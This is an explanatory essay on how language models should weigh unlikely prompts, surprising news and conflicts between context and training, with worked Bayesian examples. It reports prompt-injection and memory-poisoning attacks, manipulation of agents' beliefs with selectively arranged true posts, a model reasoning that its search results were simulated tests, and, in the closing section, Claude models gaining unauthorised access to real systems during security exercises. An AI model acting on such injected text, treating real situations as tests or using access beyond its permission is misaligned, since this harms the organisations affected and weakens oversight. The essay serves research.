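Even so, people can disagree about the same evidence without being irrational. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one showing that it deters crime and one showing that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident of their original opinion. Alan Jern and colleagues showed that a Bayesian who suspects researchers of distorting their findings can do the same. The change in the readers' opinions doesn't show whether that suspicion was reasonable, because that depends on what they already knew about researchers. Gershman also concedes that motivated reasoning can explain many of the same findings.

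Earman faces this problem with people who say that aliens have abducted them. Babbage's result about independent witnesses suggests that their number should be persuasive, but Earman would not believe them even if there were hundreds of millions. Giving abductions a prior of zero would be rash, since many stars have planets, and an absurdly small prior would only postpone the problem. Instead, Earman denies that the witnesses are independent, because their similar drawings of the aliens probably come from television, and suspects that many are not even minimally reliable. Psychologists could investigate these claims about the channel. Earman would also be persuaded by evidence from outside the channel, such as pieces of a flying saucer.

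## What should a text predictor infer from an unlikely prompt?

A language model is a program trained to predict how a text continues. In use, it receives only its *context*, which is the prompt someone typed and any documents or search results that other software added. Someone who doubts a telescope can examine it, but a language model without further tools can judge its context only from the text itself.

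Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe an ideal predictor for this situation. They compare the process that collected its training text to a camera, through which it sees a small part of the world. Given the start of a text, the predictor works out which situations could have put those words in front of the camera, and how probable each one is. It then continues the text accordingly:

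P(continuation | prompt) = sum over situations s of P(s | prompt) × P(continuation | prompt, s)

The predictor's probability for a continuation is the average of its probabilities in each possible situation, weighted by the posterior probability of that situation. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which the hidden variables are the task and the cues in the prompt that point to it.

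The predictor's inference depends on what other information it has. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, it learns that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it might infer that he went home to his family, but an earthquake becomes a better explanation if it has evidence that he grew up in the Bay Area.

### A paper from 2090

Suppose the prompt is the first page of a paper dated 2090, which announces a complete solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intended. At least four situations could explain it:

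- The paper is real. The training data can't contain a paper from 2090, but the predictor may be unsure when the collection of its data ended.
- It is fiction or a joke.
- Someone wrote it as a prompt, to find out what a model would add.
- Another AI system wrote it.

The right continuation differs in each case. A real paper would give the solution, a story only has to sound convincing, and a prompt might continue with further instructions.

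In 2023, GPT-3.5 seemed sensitive to such differences. When Hubinger and colleagues gave it only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added that this was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction saying that the report would present one. But a model can continue such a prompt plausibly with text that only claims to solve the problem, so the introduction doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was trying to solve it.

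### Why less likely conditions favor the wrong explanation

Suppose the predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the existence of a powerful AI that would fake whatever document we ask for. If human researchers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the document, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that humans wrote it. If their chance was one in a billion, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the AI did. The AI's prior probability is the same in both cases, but the human explanation is a million times less probable in the second.

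Hubinger and colleagues conclude that there is a limit to what one can safely ask a predictor for. Once a condition is less probable than the existence of an AI that could have written the prompt, the predictor should mostly continue the text as that AI would. They consider this dangerous because a hostile AI might manipulate readers with a false solution, and even a rough imitation of its text could do harm. The limit also changes as AI improves. An exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of exceptional human players in 1990, but of a computer by 2022.

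The argument assumes that the AI knows what we will ask for, so that the document is practically certain if the AI exists. But the AI, like any deceiver, can't make every possible document certain. If it would produce this one only one time in 1,000, the limit falls from one in a million to one in a billion. Hubinger and colleagues mention this adjustment in a footnote.

They discuss several remedies, none of which they regard as complete:

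- *Add evidence.* The prompt could include reviews of the paper, or signed statements from researchers who have checked it. This helps against fiction, but a capable AI could fake these too.
- *Label the training text.* If every training document carried its true date and web address, a prompt with the label of a reliable future source would be harder to explain as fiction. The label is still only an observation, and the predictor may suspect that someone has faked it.
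- *Describe a world without powerful AI.* The prompt could report that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But if the disaster had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the human explanation becomes 1,000 times less probable, and an AI that already exists could have invented the news.
- *Remove AI-written text from the training data.* The predictor might then learn that its camera never shows such text. Some would probably slip through, and an AI could also persuade humans to write what it wants.
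- *Ask for less.* One can try a series of less and less probable conditions, and stop when the answers no longer improve.

The last is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on what the predictor believes about its camera, but it means giving up on anything that no group of humans could plausibly have written.

### Do real models make this inference?

Hubinger and colleagues present the hidden situations as a way to think about a model's behavior, and they list other possibilities, such as the model being a loose collection of heuristics. Their small test gave mixed results. When they asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted one about snow in New York in July.

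van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a clearer failure. They asked models for the current year, and separately recorded which verb tense the models preferred after phrases such as "In 2031 there". The year at which the preference changes from the past tense to the present or future is the year that the model's grammar implies. They then stated a current year in the prompt, trying 351 years between 1900 and 2250. A small model trained to use such statements gave the right year 94.6% of the time, but its tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The best of nine newer models always gave the right year and matched its tenses to it in 53% of cases. A predictor that inferred one situation and wrote everything from within it would have changed both.

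Models can also hold information about a text's origin without using it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models whether German texts were written by humans or AI. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states distinguished the two well, but the models' own answers were often no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

The strongest current models do much better when asked directly who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and misclassified one of 9,687 human texts as AI-written. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. These models sometimes cited a date in the text as evidence, but their verdicts seldom depended on it. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents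 to 2026, three of the strongest models each changed at most four verdicts about who wrote them.

So a current model can make much of the inference that Hubinger and colleagues describe. That doesn't mean it will do so unprompted and let the result shape everything it writes, and the experiment with verb tenses suggests that smaller models don't.

### Two settings with different base rates

Even an ideal predictor would make mistakes if it took its priors from the wrong setting. People wrote most training text for other readers, but most of the text a model receives in use is addressed to the model. The table uses invented figures to show how much this difference matters for the paper dated 2090. It leaves out the possibility that the paper is real, which is negligible both in training and in use.

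| Explanation | Chance of such an opening | Share of training text | Posterior in training | Share of text in use | Posterior in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or joke | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| Another AI's output | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Prompt written for a model | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 90% | 98% |

Whether the same page is almost certainly fiction or almost certainly a prompt depends on which of the two settings it appears in. Most people who write such a prompt want to see what the paper might contain, not to trick the model, so a useful model recognises the page as a prompt but still continues it as a paper. Hubinger and colleagues think training could produce this habit, but they are uncertain whether it will.

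The mismatch makes a model too suspicious of some inputs and too trusting of others. Training data end at a cutoff date, so any training document with a later date is fiction or a mistake. A model could learn that this is always true, yet in use it will meet genuine documents with later dates every day. Web pages with hidden instructions for AI systems were rare in the training data, but they may be a regular hazard for a model that reads web pages on someone's behalf. Such a model is too trusting if it continues to take pages at face value. The same shift in base rates gives a model some reason to suspect that an odd prompt is a test.

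Laubrock's results suggest that telling a model the base rates is unreliable. He told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. If we read a model's answer probabilities as its beliefs, going from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of AI authorship by 16. Before the training that turns them into assistants, the models multiplied the odds by between 1.2 and 4. After that training, five of the six multiplied them by between about 40 and 56,000, and the size of the effect depended on the wording.

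### Likely reports can mislead

A text's probability is not a reliable guide to its honesty, so a model shouldn't distrust text just because it is unlikely. True news is often improbable, and so is authentic text in an unfamiliar style. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that models trained mainly on recent text can do worse than chance at recognising authentic period answers by their likelihood, because they may assign modern phrasing a higher probability.

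Manipulation does not require improbable statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make models accept 1,090 rumours about six real events, using only posts consistent with the source records. One AI agent selected true material and arranged it into a story that suggested the rumour, a second split the story into short posts and ordered them, and a third checked each post against the sources. No post was allowed to present the rumour as an established fact. A model then summarised the posts without knowing the rumour, and afterwards had to judge whether they supported it.

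Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs. In one case, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages and, separately, a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages. When five copies of a model voted on each rumour, the majority still accepted 60–75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model that reviewed the posts and all five reports accepted 58–70%. The copies had all read the same posts, so their agreement added almost no evidence. The 14 models didn't include the strongest current ones, and some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so the experiment measures unsupported belief more than false belief.

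A Bayesian can explain what went wrong by how the posts were selected, even if no single post is suspicious. Suppose there are 20 facts about an event, and each has a 60% chance of pointing towards a rumour if the rumour is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If someone picks six facts at random and they all point towards the rumour, the Bayes factor in its favour is 1.5⁶, or about 11. But if someone looked for six such facts to show us, the Bayes factor is only 1.14, because they would probably have found six whether or not the rumour was true.

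Models can't protect against misleading stories by not connecting facts, since they also need to connect facts to reach correct conclusions. When Hu and colleagues built stories in which the posts did establish the conclusion, the models' responses to individual posts varied in much the same way as they did for the misleading stories. A post's influence on a model therefore doesn't show whether that influence is justified.

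### Limiting a claim by its origin

If the content of a claim can't show whether to trust it, a system can look at where the claim came from. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory for AI agents that does this. For each fact, such as which database a project uses, the memory stores a probability for every possible value and updates them by Bayes' rule. Each report has a reliability r, the probability that a source of this kind gives the right value:

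r = min(trust in the origin, trust suggested by the wording)

Confident wording can't raise r above the limit set by the origin. Without that limit, an attacker could make r high just by sounding sure. A false claim phrased as "confirmed" and "verified" received a reliability of 0.96 based on its wording, compared with 0.25 for a hedged one.

In a simulation, four trusted reports established a fact, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false reports through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The attack never succeeded against the capped memory, but with 50 false reports it always succeeded against a memory that kept the latest value, one that went with the majority, and one that judged by wording.

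If a fact has two possible values, a report from a channel with trust r multiplies the odds of the value it asserts by r/(1 − r). When r = 0.2, this factor is one quarter, so each false report makes the false value less probable, and an attacker who sends more of them lowers its probability further. But a true report through such a channel also makes the true value less probable. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

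A report from a source that knows nothing should not change the odds, so the rule treats poor sources like habitual liars. It might be better to limit the total weight of all reports from one channel, since a single deceiver may control them all. A few true corrections could then still have some effect, but the fiftieth repetition would have almost none.

Any such rule also depends on identifying a claim's true origin. When the attacker passed the false claim through a tool the system trusted, the attack succeeded every time. Tracing the claim back to its original source restored the protection, but Singh leaves building general software for this tracing to future work. The tests were synthetic, and Singh assigned the trust levels by hand.

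### Acting before the explanation is settled

A model often doesn't have to decide which explanation is right before it responds. Suppose an assistant that handles a company's payments reads that a supplier has changed its bank account, and thinks this is 95% likely to be true. Paying the wrong account would cost $10,000, and phoning the supplier costs $20. Paying at once has an expected loss of $500, so the assistant should arrange the call even though the message is probably true. The call is worth making unless the probability of fraud is below 0.2%. If the assistant only has to summarise the message, it can report the change as the message's claim without checking it.

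Hu and colleagues tested a version of this. They let models answer "uncertain", and warned them when a monitoring program found that the posts promoted a conclusion that no single post established. The share of correct decisions rose by 11 to 29 percentage points on stories about the real events, and by 6 to 14 points on rewritten stories with fictional names, where it reached 68–77%. But "uncertain" counted as not accepting the claim, and 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, so a model that accepted nothing would have scored 66%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the models accepting fewer claims overall, rather than judging them better.

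Reluctance causes harm when the strange report is true and urgent. A quick check through a different channel avoids that harm. The assistant should phone the supplier on the number from an old invoice, because anyone who faked the message could also have faked the phone number in it.

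## How do language models respond to true reports that contradict their training?

In November 2025, a day before Google released its model Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told it that the year was 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it replied that Karpathy was trying to trick it. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), he then showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches. The model called them fabricated and pointed out supposed signs of AI manipulation. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model read the current headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

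Some of this was reasonable, because anyone who can fake one article can fake ten. The extra screenshots therefore added little evidence, while the search results came through a channel that Karpathy didn't control. But the prior was wrong, because a model in use should expect to see dates later than its training data.

Suppose that if the year is 2025, one user in ten will show the model a genuine article from that year, and that if it is 2024, one user in a hundred will show it a fake article dated 2025. Seeing an article dated 2025 then multiplies the odds that the year is 2025 by ten. If the model started at 1,000 to 1 in favor of 2024, it should still favor 2024 by 100 to 1 and treat the article as fake. If it started at even odds, it should favor 2025 by 10 to 1 and accept the article as genuine.

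### Denying the news

On 3 January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, *Wired* asked the free versions of several chatbots why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen". Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* adds that ChatGPT blamed the supposed confusion on sensational headlines and social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

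The training data of that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, so they would have contained no report of the capture whether or not it happened. The absence of a report therefore had a Bayes factor of 1. There was good reason to consider such a capture unlikely in any given month, but not to be sure that this one hadn't happened, and the question itself was some evidence that it had.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a second test two days later, in which ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the change to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which can lead the system to spend less computation on an answer. If that happened here, the strangeness of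 the question reduced checking when it should have prompted more.

In February 2026, Jeff Kaufman described a less visible form of disbelief in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026). Asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini 3.0 Pro correctly named Pete Hegseth. But its written reasoning noted that the news items it had found were from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, which "screams alternate reality or satire to me". On another question, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it, then chose to answer as if the results were real. Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of time on elaborate hypothetical scenarios.

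A correct answer therefore doesn't show that a model believes the report it is using, since someone who thinks a document is fictional can still say what is in it. The model's belief matters when the right action depends on whether the events are real, or when the model would behave differently because it suspects a test. In the comments on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, another user reports often seeing such reasoning. The comments also include a guess that it is a side effect of training the model to resist manipulative prompts.

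All these cases are anecdotes. People publish the conversations that went wrong, so nobody can use them to estimate how often models reject true news. The models are also no longer the newest. In the authorship experiment by Desai and colleagues, altered years hardly affected three of the strongest models. This is slight evidence that a recent date alone no longer confuses such models, but it comes from a different task.

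### How researchers create a conflict

Experiments can measure these responses in a way anecdotes can't, because the researchers know which reports are true. They usually begin by asking a model a question without supporting text, to record what it learned in training. They then ask again with a passage in the model's context that gives a different, false answer. The model may adopt the passage's answer, keep the correct one, decline to answer or make an unrelated mistake. Researchers also need to test true passages, because a model could avoid adopting any false answers by ignoring every passage.

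Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash alter each of the supporting texts for 2,250 questions by swapping a name, shifting a date, introducing a contradiction or adding distracting evidence. With an ordinary prompt, the same model then answered 63% of the questions correctly. It answered 73.5% correctly when the prompt told it to override the text wherever it conflicted with established facts, and 78.1% when it also had to write down the text's answer and its own and find the claim on which they differed.

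Without any text, the model answered only 44.7% correctly, so the altered texts still helped more than they hurt, presumably because much of what they contained was true. In a harsher test, where the text asserted a popular misconception, an ordinary prompt produced only 15% correct answers. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can reach a correct answer in several ways, such as by noticing the conflict or by ignoring the text.

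An earlier benchmark, ClashEval (2024), tested whether false passages could override what models knew and whether true passages could correct their mistakes. According to Lai and Huang (2026) in *FutureBench*, it measured how a model's preference for the passage varied with how far the passage's claim had been altered and how confident the model was in its own answer. Models often accepted false passages, particularly when their own knowledge was weak. A Bayesian would also accept a passage's claim more readily when less confident in its own answer, but not if the claim were so extreme that an error in the passage explained it better.

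Lai and Huang's own benchmark separates events that happened before the models' training cutoffs from those that happened after. Each of its 3,629 questions is about a dated news event and comes with three passages of similar length and style. One passage supports the true answer, one supports an invented answer and one doesn't contain an answer. The standard prompt says that the passage may be wrong and asks for the answer the model believes is correct.

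| Model | False answers adopted, events before cutoff | False answers adopted, events after cutoff | Correct answers from true passages, events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 71.6% | 71.6% |

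These models accepted false passages about recent events far more often than they rejected true ones. They had little knowledge to check the passages against, since without a passage they could answer only 1.3–10% of the questions about events after their cutoffs. GPT-5.1 was much better at rejecting false passages about earlier events, for which it usually knew the answer.

The results are consistent with the stories about Gemini and ChatGPT. Most of the questions are about a single detail of an event, such as a name, and a wrong name is no more surprising than the right one, whereas the capture of a president is much harder to believe. Kaufman's Gemini would also have scored well on the benchmark, because it records only the final answer. The newest model in the table dates from November 2025, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

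### When a request to check makes things worse

Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that told the models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then to answer from it or decline. For events before the cutoff, all five models adopted more false answers than with the standard prompt. The share rose from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini. With the new prompt, o4-mini adopted the false answer on 976 questions where it previously had not, and avoided it on only six where it previously had.

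The prompt instructed models to check whether the passage was relevant, consistent and complete. False passages passed this check about as easily as true ones, so passing was little evidence of truth. The model's own knowledge could have exposed the false answer, but the prompt gave priority to the passage. The same prompt also made models reject good evidence. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages about these events fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer.

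For events after the training cutoff, asking models to check made some of them more cautious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adopting the false answer on 247 questions, but on 243 of them it declined to answer rather than giving the correct answer. It also declined to answer 290 questions it had previously answered correctly from true passages. A model with no independent knowledge of an event can avoid accepting false reports only by also rejecting many true ones.

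A different prompt worked better where the models did have knowledge. It included a warning that the passage might be misleading and an instruction to trust their own knowledge first. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had lost to false passages under the checking prompt, and every model's accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point. But for recent events, the prompt reduced o4-mini's adoption of false answers only from 82.3% to 75.2% and lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

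These comparisons have some weaknesses. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers, and the prompts differed in wording as well as in what they asked for. The passages also had no named source, whereas a reader of real news can usually see who published it.

### How often is the context right?

Whether a model should trust its context or its memory depends on how reliable each of them is. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no rule fixed in advance can work well everywhere. They give one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining. If a share π of contexts are right, the average score of a fixed rule is:

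score = π × (score when the context is right) + (1 − π) × (score when the context is wrong)

If a fraction π of contexts are right, always following the context scores 2π − 1. If the model's memory is right 70% of the time, always trusting memory scores 0.4, so following the context is better only if more than 70% of contexts are right. Someone who knows π can choose the higher-scoring rule in each setting.

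Bayes' rule gives the odds for a particular conflict. Suppose that the context and the memory make mistakes independently, that the memory is right with probability m, and that exactly one of the two is right. The odds in favor of the context are then:

[π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − m) / m]

| Contexts that are right | Memories that are right | Odds of context to memory |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 3.9 to 1 |
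| 50% | 70% | 0.43 to 1 |
| 90% | 5% | 171 to 1 |
| 50% | 5% | 19 to 1 |

The last two rows resemble Lai and Huang's questions about recent events, where the models' own answers were nearly always wrong or missing. A model's memory of a stable fact stays reliable for longer. A model might reasonably assign a 90% probability to a president who was in office in September 2024 still being in office 16 months later. If search results contradict this, and results on such matters are right 99% of the time, the odds still favor the search results by 11 to 1.

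Some systems instead weight the context according to how strongly it disagrees with the model's memory. AdaCAD, for example, compares the model's next-word predictions with and without the context, and gives the context more weight the more they differ. Pham Van and Tran object that this difference is the same whether the context or the memory is wrong. A low predictive probability has a similar limit, since it is a reason to look for an explanation but doesn't show which explanation is right.

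The GRACE benchmark gives each question four sets of linked facts from Wikidata. One set is correct, one lacks a fact needed for the answer, one has a wrong fact in its place, and one has both the right and the wrong fact. When the context had only the wrong fact, AdaCAD gave it an average weight of 0.375 on questions the model could answer correctly by itself and 0.367 on questions it couldn't. On the first group of questions, wrong contexts led to wrong answers 20% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 70% of the time with AdaCAD. When the context was correct, AdaCAD performed best of all the methods.

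Pham Van and Tran's system prompts the model to list relevant facts from its training, and a small trained program estimates how likely each is to be true. The system then calculates a probability for each possible answer, using a value of π that the user supplies, and gives no answer if none of these probabilities exceeds one half. Across the four kinds of context, the system scored 45.3 points out of 100 with Qwen3.5, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. With the smaller Llama 3.1, it scored 35.0, compared with 27.5.

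On questions that Qwen could answer by itself, an ordinary prompt produced the right answer for only 8.2% of the wrong contexts, although the model was allowed to use its own knowledge. Writing down the facts first raised this to 67%. The advantage disappeared on questions where the model didn't know the answer.

The argument is sound, but the user still has to find π. In one of their comparisons, Pham Van and Tran set it to the true share of right contexts, which nobody knows exactly in practice. Using a single π for a whole system would also mean trusting a news agency and a forum joke equally. Pham Van and Tran mention the search engine that in May 2024 advised people to put glue on pizza, based on a joke in a forum thread. A separate value for each kind of source would be harder to estimate but more useful.

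### Do models update by Bayes' rule?

Conflict experiments record which answer wins, but a Bayesian also needs to change its confidence by the right amount. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured this using the probabilities that models give to pieces of text. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". For two such hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and the evidence x, they calculated:

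expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between a model's expected and observed updates over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and earlier conversation. The expected update is the log of the Bayes factor, calculated from the model's own likelihoods, and the observed update is the change in the log odds. Among the models for which Imran and colleagues give detailed figures, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters, and larger models generally scored higher.

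A high correlation doesn't show that the updates are large enough. A model that always moved the logarithm of the odds half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also fitted a line to the updates, which would have a slope of 1 for a perfect Bayesian. The slopes were between 0.30 and 0.48. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 100 multiplies them by only about 9, as if the reasoner had tempered the likelihood by raising it to the power 0.48.

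The slope was also lower for evidence that the model considered less likely, so these models underreacted most to the most surprising statements. Part of this underreaction may be an artefact, because the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and random errors in the expected updates would lower the slope. The models were all fairly small and had not been trained as assistants.

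Newer models can do much better when they reason before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models in invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. Each model received the priors and the probability distributions behind the experimental results, and had to choose experiments and update its probabilities for the eight classes. When models had to answer without reasoning first, they ended up giving the correct class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. With reasoning, their posteriors were nearly exact, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian did.

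In a harder version, the likelihoods had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but could not run one, and sometimes reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal Bayesian.

The models were less consistent across conversations than within one. When Filbry and colleagues asked for the probabilities of related events in separate chats, the answers would have let a bookmaker construct a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for most models and rules of probability. When they asked within a single chat, this happened in about 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma.

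These results show that a current model can calculate a posterior once it has a complete list of hypotheses and their likelihoods, but a model reading the news has neither. In Kaufman's examples, Gemini's reasoning about the date went wrong before any calculation, because it gave too little probability to the possibility that the search results were recent.

### Overreaction and disbelief

Models can also overreact to surprising evidence. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave people and Llama 3.1 70B short stories about sports tournaments and asked how strong each athlete was. When a fast athlete lost once to a slower one, the model sometimes rated them equal or reversed their order, even though the other results favored the first athlete. People changed their estimates less. Wong and colleagues call this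 analysis tentative, since they noticed the pattern by reading examples and didn't measure how common it was.

Suppose earlier races put the odds that Ann is faster than Beth at 20 to 1. If the faster athlete wins 80% of races, a single loss by Ann divides those odds by four, leaving them at 5 to 1. If the reasoner forgets that athletes have bad days and assumes that the faster one wins 99% of races, the same loss divides the odds by 99 and makes Beth the favorite by about 5 to 1. The system that matched people best in the experiment had Llama write a small probabilistic program for each story, in which an athlete's effort could vary from race to race, so a loss could be due to low effort.

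Even a perfect Bayesian can overreact to one surprising report and refuse to believe another, as language models do. Suppose 1% of the texts a model reads are fiction or tests, and 1% of those would make a particular claim. Suppose also that if the claim were true, a true report of it would be certain to appear. If the claim's prior probability is one in ten, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the report is true, but if it is one in a million, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the report is fiction or a test.

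A model can get either kind of case wrong by leaving out an explanation or misjudging its prior. In the sports stories, nobody doubts the report that the fast athlete lost, so a model that leaves out effort has to change its estimate of the athlete's speed. In Karpathy's conversation, Gemini attributed the evidence to forgery and gave little weight to the possibility that it was 2025. Once the search results had ruled out forgery by Karpathy, the model abandoned its old date completely. The underreaction that Imran and colleagues found may be a separate matter, since they measured word probabilities in smaller models instead of stated judgments.

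### Anomalies that go unnoticed

A model must notice a surprising observation before it can misjudge it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this by placing complete solutions where AI agents would come across them during a task. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file with an obvious name in the agent's working folder. The agents listed the file in 79–81% of runs, but opened or ran it in only 37–50%.

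The gap was even larger in AppWorld, where agents manage emails, notes and calendars through simulated apps. According to the documentation, one command "returns the complete solution to this task". OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b displayed this text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

Some agents may have chosen not to use the planted solutions because it looked like cheating, and the rates don't distinguish this from failing to notice. But the prompt that most increased use of the solutions in Terminal-Bench also gave the best results on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions. This suggests that at least part of the problem is inattention to useful information. More reasoning also increased use of the solutions. In Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b came across the solution, the model used it 18% of the time with little reasoning and 46% with a lot.

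Training on a narrow set of tasks made agents less likely to use what they found. A Cohere model trained on AppWorld tasks used the solution command at least once in ten attempts on 27% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 42% after training on a more varied set of command-line tasks. A model that has learned one reliable way to do a job may be less likely to investigate anything unexpected, much as a Bayesian with a very concentrated prior hardly responds to ordinary evidence.

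Other systems have missed signs that something was wrong. *Agon* (2026) describes an AI research system that trained a robot to handle an object. The robot never touched the object in 1,280 attempts, but the software reported every attempt as a normal completion and the research system didn't detect the failure. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) found that language models never flagged corrupted sensor readings in the 30 explanations they wrote. The study tested only one size of error and didn't check whether a simple detector would have caught it.

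Models also differ in what they recognise as abnormal. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, had three small models use a tool that occasionally failed. When nobody asked about the failure, only some models recognised it as abnormal. When the prompt demanded an explanation after every failure, the explanations were longest (about 28 words) at a 5% failure rate and shorter (17–19 words) for the rarest failures. Length is a crude measure of surprise, but this result doesn't support the idea that a model always responds more strongly to a rarer event.

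To notice an anomaly, a reasoner has to compare what it sees with what it expected. A language model predicts every word it reads, so it could in principle detect any word with high surprisal. But the phrase "completed normally" has low surprisal even when the event it describes is impossible. The robot's failure would have been obvious only to a reader who asked how often the robot should have touched the object.

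Ordinary software can make that comparison for the model. In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026), a program summarised the sensor data and supplied profiles of known types of event. The language model Qwen 3.5 used these to confirm or reject another system's classifications, with 91% precision. It still did badly when different events produced similar readings, and for one type of event its first choice was right only 7% of the time.

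### Reading a claim and training on it

A model can use what it learned in training to judge a report in its context, but training on a report changes that knowledge itself, so the two can have very different effects. Models trained on texts that labelled outlandish claims as false have absorbed the claims anyway, a failure named *negation neglect* in a May 2026 preprint. A Bayesian who trusted the labels would instead become more confident that the claims were false. The models may have absorbed the claims partly because training adjusts a model to predict the words of each text, and a text that denies a claim usually has to state it.

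A language model might reject a true report in a conversation yet learn a false one in training, even when the training text warns that it is false. To correct a model's false belief, developers may do better to train it on texts that state the truth than on texts that repeat the error and deny it.

More training doesn't always update everything that depends on a fact, either. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the year that models state with the year their verb tenses imply, and traced the two to different stages of training. The tenses reflected the general text that models are first trained on. In 13 models at that stage, the year implied by the tenses was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. The stated year became reliable only later, when developers trained the models on examples of instructions and answers.

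Van Adrichem and colleagues trained eight models further on examples with altered years, but only one model then used verb tenses that matched the new year. Directly editing the models' weights could change either the tenses or the stated year, but an edit designed for one didn't change the other.

Ordinary training seems to give models some protection against false reports about individual news events. GPT-5.1 adopted 43% of the false answers about events before its training cutoff and 92% of those about later events, though the two sets of questions also differed in topic and difficulty. Lai and Huang suggest giving the same passages to future models, whose training data will include the later events. This would keep the questions the same, but the models would differ in other ways too.

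## How do language models weigh evidence about whether their situation is real?

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic analysed the incidents that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

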